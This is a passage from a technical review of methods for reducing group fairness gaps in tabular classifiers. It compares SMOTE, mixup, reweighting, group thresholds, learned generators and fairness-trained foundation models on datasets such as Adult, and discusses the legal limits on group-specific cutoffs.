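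Liu also tried the common correction after SMOTE. With gradient boosting on Adult, it raised the calibration error from 3.5 to 8.2 points. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the features of the scarce class as well as its frequency, which also changes the second factor in the equation. The effect on Adult is probably so large for a simpler reason, which is that trees can separate the synthetic rows from real ones by their fractional categories. Real people then keep roughly their original probabilities, and the correction adjusts for a distortion that those probabilities never had.

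A safer repair is to fit a curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies on held-out real rows. Isotonic regression, one such method, cut the error after SMOTE on Adult from 2.4 to 1.1 points. Over all five tables, it also lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.867 to 0.846, slightly below the 0.850 of ordinary training, so SMOTE's gain in ranking disappeared. Liu did not measure calibration by group. Like the common correction, a single curve for everybody can be right on average while predictions are too high for women and too low for men.

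Separate curves for each group would solve that, and multicalibration post-processing is a version of the same idea. The number of held-out rows limits this approach. If half the people in a bin are positive, measuring the positive rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 people. With ten equally full bins, that means 1,000 held-out people per group. Adult has enough women for this, but a group of 28 is far too small.

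### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Philosophers and lawyers call the second case levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme form in image classifiers, where many fairness methods narrowed the gap by making the model worse for every group, with the largest drop for the group on which it had performed best.

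They trace this to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Such a network has hardly any errors on the training rows, so it has no gap there for a penalty to correct. The gap on new images comes from poor generalisation. A method that simply degrades the network can still narrow that gap, since a constant or random classifier has equal error rates in every group. On tables, models usually make plenty of training errors, and methods that balance those errors have more to work with. The risk is therefore smaller, but a user can't rule it out from a gap and an accuracy figure. Here are two invented outcomes on Adult:

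| | Before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, men | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate, women | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| False positive rate, men | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| False positive rate, women | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 15 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 21 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 85% | 85% |

The last three rows, which most papers report, are the same for both methods. The first two show that method A finds more high-earning women, while method B finds fewer high earners of either sex. Accuracy for each sex would not reveal the problem, because method B raises women's accuracy from 92.8% to 93.4% by predicting low income more often.

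Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group. On a dataset like Adult, it works better to report accuracy for the worst cell, where a cell is a combination of group and label. The worst cell here is high-earning women, whose accuracy rises to 58% with method A and falls to 48% with method B. Reporting only the lowest true positive rate across groups is not enough, because a model that predicts the positive class for everyone scores 100%.

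### Mixup and resampling for the worst cell

*Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) studies the error in the worst cell directly. It compares ordinary training with three remedies: weighting every cell equally, discarding rows until all cells are as small as the smallest, and mixing rows that share a label but come from different groups. The first two remedies have the same expected loss for any data and any number of cells, so with unlimited data they lead to the same model.

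For mixing, the theory needs stronger assumptions. Each cell is a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape, and the two labels are equally common. Each label has one rare cell, and the rare cells are the same size. The label shift and the group shift are the same for everyone and at right angles to each other, after adjusting for the shape of the clouds. For the best linear model under squared loss, all three remedies then have the same error in the worst cell:

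worst-cell error = Φ(−D / 2)

Here D is the size of the label shift in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With D = 2, the error is 16%.

Suppose the group shift is also 2 standard deviations and each rare cell holds 5% of the rows. Their formula for ordinary training gives an error of 36% in the rare cells and 9% in the common ones. All three remedies bring the error to 16% in every cell. Accuracy rises by 20 points in the rare cells and falls by 7 in the common ones, while overall accuracy falls from 89% to 84%. The gap closes partly through levelling down, but mostly because the rare cells improve.

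The Adult dataset doesn't fit the assumptions because high earners are scarce in both groups and the group shift partly resembles the label shift. When the shifts overlap, the formulas no longer guarantee a tie. Relative to the spread of the data, resampling discourages use of the group direction with strength 1/4, and mixing does so with strength 1 / (4(α + 1)), which is half as strong at α = 1.

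With limited data, discarding rows is the most wasteful remedy. Its error bound depends on the size of the smallest cell, while the bound for weighting depends on the size of the whole table. The bound for mixing also includes the size of the smallest cell, because half of every mixed row comes from the scarcer group. In the researchers' simulations, however, all the methods approached their best models at similar speeds.

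Welfert and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an image network on three standard datasets. The worst-cell errors were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Discarding | Weighting | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 9.1% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 56.7% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Birds on land or water | 14.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

All three remedies helped, but none was best in every case. Giving the rare cells more influence seems to matter much more than interpolating.

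*UMIX* (2022) supports this with an experiment on the bird images, where ordinary mixup lowered accuracy in the worst cell from 63.7% to 56.2%, and a version that used the group labels reached 68.0%. The suggested reason is that mixup alone doesn't give scarce groups any more influence. Ordinary mixup did succeed in the study by Halevy and colleagues, but they measured calibration, which can improve without the model finding more people in a scarce cell.

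### Wrong labels in a scarce cell

Weighting magnifies the labelling errors in a rare cell just as interpolation does. Suppose Adult's labels were all correct and someone flipped 10% of them at random. About 1,442 low-earning women would be labelled high earners, and 177 high-earning women would be labelled low earners. The cell for high-earning women would then have 3,034 rows, 48% of them wrong, compared with 20% in the cell for high-earning men. The 1,442 mislabelled women would carry 3% of the total weight in ordinary training and 12% after the four cells were balanced.

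Errors in the recorded group do similar damage. If 10% of the entries for sex were wrong, about 38% of the people recorded as high-earning women would be men. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves, under assumptions like those above, that the worst-cell accuracy of weighting and discarding falls as group labels become noisier. Ordinary training doesn't use the group labels, so the noise doesn't affect it.

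*Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) extends the theory to label noise because these remedies "rely heavily on well-labeled subpopulations". Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) propose using each row's nearest neighbours to correct its label before retraining the last layer, and report state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy over a wide range of random label noise. In a table like Adult, the neighbours of a correctly labelled high-earning woman may mostly be low earners, so a user should check how many labels the correction changes in each cell.

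Real labelling errors may not be random. If officials judged one group more harshly, the errors would cluster in that group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test for this case, in which up to 60% of the labels in the minority subgroups are wrong and no errors are added elsewhere. Above 50%, most labels in a rare subgroup are wrong, so adding more rows like them would train the model to predict the wrong label.

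## Choosing between mixing rows and other remedies

Mixing narrows gaps mainly by giving more influence to cells with few rows, and weighting the existing rows can do the same without creating new ones. Other remedies leave the training data as it is and adjust the classifier's decisions. Each remedy has requirements that often rule it out, however well it would work.

| Remedy | Group labels for training rows | Group of each new person | Retraining the model | Differentiable model |
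|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing rows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting or copying rows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Learned generator | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fair Mixup penalty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One lower threshold for everybody | No | No | No | No |
| Separate threshold for each group | Only for held-out rows | Yes | No | No |
| Foundation model trained for fairness | Yes, for the user's labelled rows | No | No | No |

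Multicalibration post-processing has the same needs as separate thresholds.

### Reweighting and copying

The usual form of reweighting makes the label independent of the group:

weight of a cell = (rows in its group × rows with its label) / (all rows × rows in the cell)

On Adult, this gives high-earning women a weight of 2.19, high-earning men 0.79, low-earning women 0.85 and low-earning men 1.09. Both sexes then have a weighted base rate of 23.9%. Unlike the weights for full balancing, these don't change the overall share of high earners.

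Lin and Stinar (2026), in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, compared reweighting with SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE on four sets of student records. A random forest predicted who would pass, and the groups were men and women. The table gives the size of the demographic parity gap in points:

| Course data | Students | Original | Reweighting | Fair-SMOTE | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
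| Physics | 714 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Portuguese | 649 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Mathematics | 395 | 27 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| End-of-term grades | 145 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 23 |

Reweighting left an average gap of about 4 points, compared with 11 for both Fair-SMOTE and the original data. Its average area under the ROC curve was also slightly higher than Fair-SMOTE's (0.64 versus 0.62). But the advantage comes from two of the four tables, and the smallest table has only 15 women who passed. The two methods target different cell sizes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic rows.

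Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, varied the cell sizes and kept Fair-SMOTE's recipe for making rows. They used ten datasets, five kinds of model and 50 random seeds. These are their medians for logistic regression on Adult, with race as the protected attribute:

| Target cell sizes | Ratio of selection rates | Parity gap | TPR gap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
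|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 9 | 13 | 82% | 68% |
| Equal base rates, same total size | 0.73 | 4 | 2 | 82% | 68% |
| Equal base rates, adding only to the disadvantaged group's positives | 0.80 | 3 | 6 | 82% | 69% |
| Full balancing | 0.79 | 8 | 2 | 77% | 76% |

Using the cell sizes implied by the weighting formula (the second row of results) more than halved the parity gap without reducing accuracy. Full balancing nearly doubled the ratio of selection rates but barely changed the difference between them. Judging from the figures, the model selected about 15% of one group and 6% of the other before full balancing, and about 38% and 30% afterwards. Across all the datasets, full balancing ranked first of ten on balanced accuracy and eighth on the ratio of selection rates.

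Some of the variants chose parent rows near the decision boundary. On Adult this overcorrected, and the disadvantaged group was selected at a higher rate, with a selection ratio of 1.21 in one version and 2.46 in another. Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues did not test reweighting, so their results support certain cell sizes but do not show that synthetic rows work better than weights. In the earlier comparisons, reweighting roughly matched mixing on fairness, although Ma and colleagues found SMOTE rows somewhat better than weights.

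Copying rows and weighting them are equivalent for an ordinary logistic regression, but not for every model. A decision tree that requires at least ten rows in each region can form one from 12 copies of one woman's row, but many programs count a row with a weight of 12 as only one row. In a five-nearest-neighbour model, all five neighbours may be copies of the same person's row. None of the comparisons in this section includes plain copying, and in Liu's tests on Adult, copying distorted probabilities more than SMOTE did. Copying is worth considering mainly when the software doesn't accept weights.

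### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a model selects 28.2% of men at a threshold of 0.5. To equalise selection rates, the user sets the women's threshold so that 28.2% of held-out women score above it. For equal opportunity, the user matches selection rates among high earners only. Neither adjustment changes the model or its ranking within each group.

*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025) compares this approach with SMOTE and CT-GAN, a neural generator of tabular data. The tests used seven kinds of model on Adult, with race as the protected attribute, and on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients, with sex as the protected attribute. SMOTE worked within each group, so it never mixed rows from different groups. Each cell below gives the balanced accuracy on Adult, first overall and then for the worst-off group. The thresholds are the ones chosen to help the worst-off group.

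| Model | Original | Thresholds only | SMOTE only | SMOTE and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.4 / 66.5 | 75.3 / 70.8 | 73.8 / 66.8 | 74.6 / 68.0 |
| Random forest | 77.5 / 73.5 | 81.5 / 74.8 | 78.6 / 75.6 | 80.6 / 76.0 |
| Histogram gradient boosting | 79.6 / 72.5 | 83.6 / 75.3 | 80.2 / 77.4 | 82.4 / 72.9 |
| XGBoost | 79.7 / 74.1 | 83.3 / 76.5 | 80.5 / 75.7 | 82.7 / 72.1 |
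| CatBoost | 79.4 / 74.5 | 83.8 / 77.9 | 80.8 / 76.0 | 82.8 / 75.7 |

Across both datasets, thresholds gave higher overall balanced accuracy than SMOTE in 13 of 14 cases, by up to 3.9 points. The exception was a nearest-neighbour model on the credit data. The result is less clear for the worst-off group on Adult, where SMOTE alone did better with the random forest, histogram gradient boosting and a weak linear model.

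Gittlin compared group-specific thresholds with models left at the default cutoff, but did not include a single lower threshold for everybody as a control. Balanced accuracy gives each true positive more weight when positives are rarer, so the best single threshold is about equal to the base rate, which is 24% on Adult. Much of the gain could come from lowering the threshold for everybody, which requires no group labels.

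Giving both models group thresholds makes the test of SMOTE fairer. With those thresholds, training on the original data did better than training on SMOTE data in 12 of 14 cases. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding on COMPAS that full balancing can hurt once each group has its own threshold. Adding CT-GAN rows usually helped little, except with XGBoost on Adult, where the worst-off group reached 80.0% with CT-GAN and thresholds together, compared with 76.5% with thresholds alone. Gittlin trained CT-GAN for only five passes over the data, so a better-trained generator might help more.

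Gittlin reports neither parity gaps nor true positive rates. Thresholds can close a gap in either measure on the rows used to set them, but how well this carries over to new rows depends on how many rows were used. Gittlin set aside a tenth of each table for setting thresholds. In Adult, a tenth would include about 177 high-earning women, and a true positive rate of 70% measured on that many people has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

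### Why it matters when the group label is needed

Mixing and reweighting use people's groups once, in training. Separate thresholds need the group of every applicant, and the law can prevent that.

In the United States, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores on hiring and promotion tests or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that passed women at a model score of 0.4 and men at 0.5 would fall under this ban if a court counted the model as an employment test. Lending falls under other anti-discrimination laws.

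A model trained on mixed or reweighted rows can apply one cutoff to everyone without taking sex as an input. That avoids the explicit ban on separate cutoffs, but the model may still be unlawful. The same provision forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of tests on these grounds, and an applicant could argue that group-based training does so.

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is now in force. The new *Article 4a*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data", but only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amending text in that site's *AI Act Documents* also requires appropriate safeguards for fundamental rights and freedoms.

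The original Act of 2024 had a similar permission in Article 10(5). Among other conditions, it required providers to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. A provider that reweights rows by race can delete the race column after training, but a system with a threshold for each race needs to know people's race for as long as it is in use. It would be hard to call that continued use strictly necessary if a training-time remedy worked nearly as well.

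Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines the special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. Processing data about people's sex therefore doesn't depend on Article 4a, though ordinary data-protection and equality law still applies.

### Learned generators

A learned generator fits a model to the real rows and then samples new ones from it. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) compares four such generators with SMOTE-NC, the version of SMOTE for data with both numeric and categorical columns. CTGAN and TVAE are neural networks. The Gaussian copula models each column separately and then the correlations between columns. CART builds a row one column at a time, using a decision tree to find real rows that are similar in the columns filled so far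 and copying the next value from one of them.

They trained XGBoost on four tables, with sex as the protected attribute, and varied how many rows to add to each cell. The ranges below cover all five ways of making rows on Adult:

| Rows added | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| More women, with their existing mix of labels | 11.6 to 16.0 | 14.8 to 16.2 |
| Equal labels within each sex | 11.6 to 15.5 | 14.9 to 18.9 |
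| Full balancing | 12.2 to 16.9 | 16.1 to 19.4 |
| Women's base rate raised to men's | 7.9 to 13.7 | 11.7 to 15.2 |

Raising women's base rate to men's worked best and needed fewer rows than full balancing. With that target, SMOTE-NC left an equalized odds gap of 9.5 points and a parity gap of 12.4 points, well within the range of the learned generators. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to between 85.4% and 86.0%. The target seems to matter more than the generator, as it did in tests by Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues.

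Adding rows for women while keeping their existing mix of labels widened the equal opportunity gap with all five methods, from 5.9 points to between 6.4 and 10.5. The theory of Ma and colleagues predicts this effect on Adult.

Full balancing did surprisingly little here, given how much it narrowed error-rate gaps in the Fair-SMOTE experiments. Panagiotou and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.798 for the original data, nearly equal to the 79.7% balanced accuracy that Gittlin reports for XGBoost. They therefore probably calculated the area from yes-or-no predictions, which makes the two measures identical. Full balancing with SMOTE-NC should have clearly raised the area, but it fell to 0.790. XGBoost may have distinguished synthetic rows from real ones by their fractional values, as the trees in Liu's tests probably did. CART copies values from real rows, so its synthetic rows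 can't be identified this way, and it produced the highest area, 0.814.

CART was also the fastest, taking 1.3 seconds to fit Adult and generate 10,000 rows, compared with 19 seconds for SMOTE-NC and 216 for CTGAN. In a test with eight cells, it handled one with fewer than 200 people, high-earning women who were not white. Unlike SMOTE-NC, CART can run on a table without numeric columns, such as the Dutch census.

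Diffusion models are newer, but so far they don't have a clear advantage for fairness. Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, use one to replace all the training data. The model picks each row's protected attribute at random, with every value equally likely, and then generates the rest of the row. They took the results for SMOTE and Fair Class Balancing, another resampling method, from earlier work. The table shows the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one, where 1 means parity.

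| Training data | Adult | Bank marketing | COMPAS | Mean area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.68 | not given |
| SMOTE | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.873 |
| Fair Class Balancing | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.864 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.708 |

The diffusion model had the best mean ratio but ranked people far less accurately. On the bank data, Fair Class Balancing had a better selection ratio and a much larger area under the curve (0.907 against 0.689).

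Drawing the attribute evenly makes the groups equally large, but it does not enforce demographic parity "by construction", contrary to what Nagesh and colleagues say. If the generator faithfully reproduced Adult, 30% of the synthetic men and 11% of the synthetic women would still be high earners. The better selection ratios probably come from the generator losing information about the label, since a model with less of that information usually has a smaller parity gap. The results are also unstable, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24 in the selection ratio over three seeds. On COMPAS, with about 5,000 training rows, 81% of the synthetic rows were closer to a training row than to a held-out one, which suggests that the generator had partly memorised the training data.

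The reported 47% improvement over FairTabDDPM, an earlier fair diffusion model, is doubtful too. Seven of the nine fairness and ranking figures listed for FairTabDDPM are identical to those for TabDDPM, a diffusion model with no fairness component.

### Foundation models trained for fairness

A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge number of tables. The user supplies labelled rows as context, and the network predicts labels for new rows in a single pass. It doesn't train on the user's table, so the user has no training loss to add weights or a penalty to.

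*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the original training instead. The model, FairTFM, was trained on 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, the training procedure picks a random column as the protected attribute and removes it from the features. One output of the network is trained to predict the label, and another to predict the removed attribute. A gradient reversal layer flips the training signal from the second output, so the network learns representations of rows that hide the attribute. A fairness weight sets how strongly it does this.

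With FairTFM, the user marks the protected attribute in the context rows but doesn't have to supply it for new people. In Kenfack and colleagues' probes on Alabama income data, a separate model predicted the attribute from the raw features with an area under the curve of 0.783. When it used FairTFM's representation at the highest fairness weight instead, the area fell to 0.542, close to guessing.

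The main test covered 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey. They combined five prediction problems, such as income and employment, with eight states and three protected attributes (gender, age and race). These are the averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | Parity gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness training | 77.0% | 0.801 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
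| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.760 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| FairPFN, trained for a causal form of fairness | 69.0% | 0.695 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| FairTFM, fairness weight 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, fairness weight 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

FairTFM with the lower weight was as accurate as logistic regression and had gaps about 3 points smaller, which makes this the most informative comparison. It was 4 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, partly because Kenfack and colleagues chose a small network. When they trained the same network without the fairness parts, it was about as accurate as FairTFM at the lower weight across ten tasks but had larger gaps.

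On the Alabama income data, FairTFM matched or beat ordinary models retrained with exponentiated gradient reduction on error-rate gaps by gender, but the retrained models did better by age.

Kenfack and colleagues did not test any interpolation method, so there is no direct evidence on whether FairTFM beats mixing. They report gaps between groups but not each group's true positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from levelling down. A user could also put mixed rows into the context of an ordinary foundation model, but Kenfack and colleagues did not test this.

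### A first choice for each case

The size of the smallest cell limits how well a user can verify that a remedy works. When the true positive rate is near 70%, its cross-validated estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points for a cell of 1,000 real rows, 4.6 points for 100 and 14 points for 10. Below about 100 rows, a remedy that removes a 5-point gap can look the same as one that does nothing.

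The table lists weights ahead of mixing because they take less computation and have performed about as well in most comparisons. Where the table lists mixing, it should still be used only if it outperforms weights with the same cell totals on held-out real rows. The table includes separate thresholds only for cases where the law allows them.

| Cause of the gap | Metric sought | Model | Scarcest cell | Try first |
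|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair labels | Demographic parity | Any that the user can retrain | Any size | Correct or remove suspect labels, then use weights that equalise base rates |
| Unequal base rates | Demographic parity | Any that gives scores | Over 100 | Separate thresholds |
| Unequal base rates, with no group label at decision time | Demographic parity | Logistic regression or neural network | Over 100 | Weights that equalise base rates, then the Fair Mixup penalty |
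| Unequal base rates, with no group label at decision time | Demographic parity | Tree ensemble | Over 100 | Weights that equalise base rates |
| One scarce cell | Equal opportunity | Any that accepts weights | Over 1,000 | Weights, with a search over their size |
| One scarce cell | Equal opportunity | Tree ensemble | 100 to 1,000 | Weights, compared with CART rows and within-cell interpolation |
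| One scarce cell | Equal opportunity | Nearest neighbours, or software without weights | Over 100 | Within-cell interpolation |
| Small group with a similar base rate | Equal opportunity | Any that the user can retrain | Over 100 | Weights, compared with cross-class mixing inside the small group |
| Positives scarce in every group | Balanced accuracy | Any that gives scores | Over 100 | One lower threshold for everybody |
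| Features predict the label differently in each group | Equalized odds | Any | Over 1,000 in each group's smaller cell | Separate models where lawful, otherwise one model that can fit both patterns |
| Any, in a model the user can't retrain | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Fixed model | Over 100 | Separate thresholds |
| Any, with no training on the user's table | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Foundation model | Over 100 | FairTFM, compared with weighted logistic regression |
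| Any | Any | Any | Under 100 | Collect more real rows before relying on any remedy |
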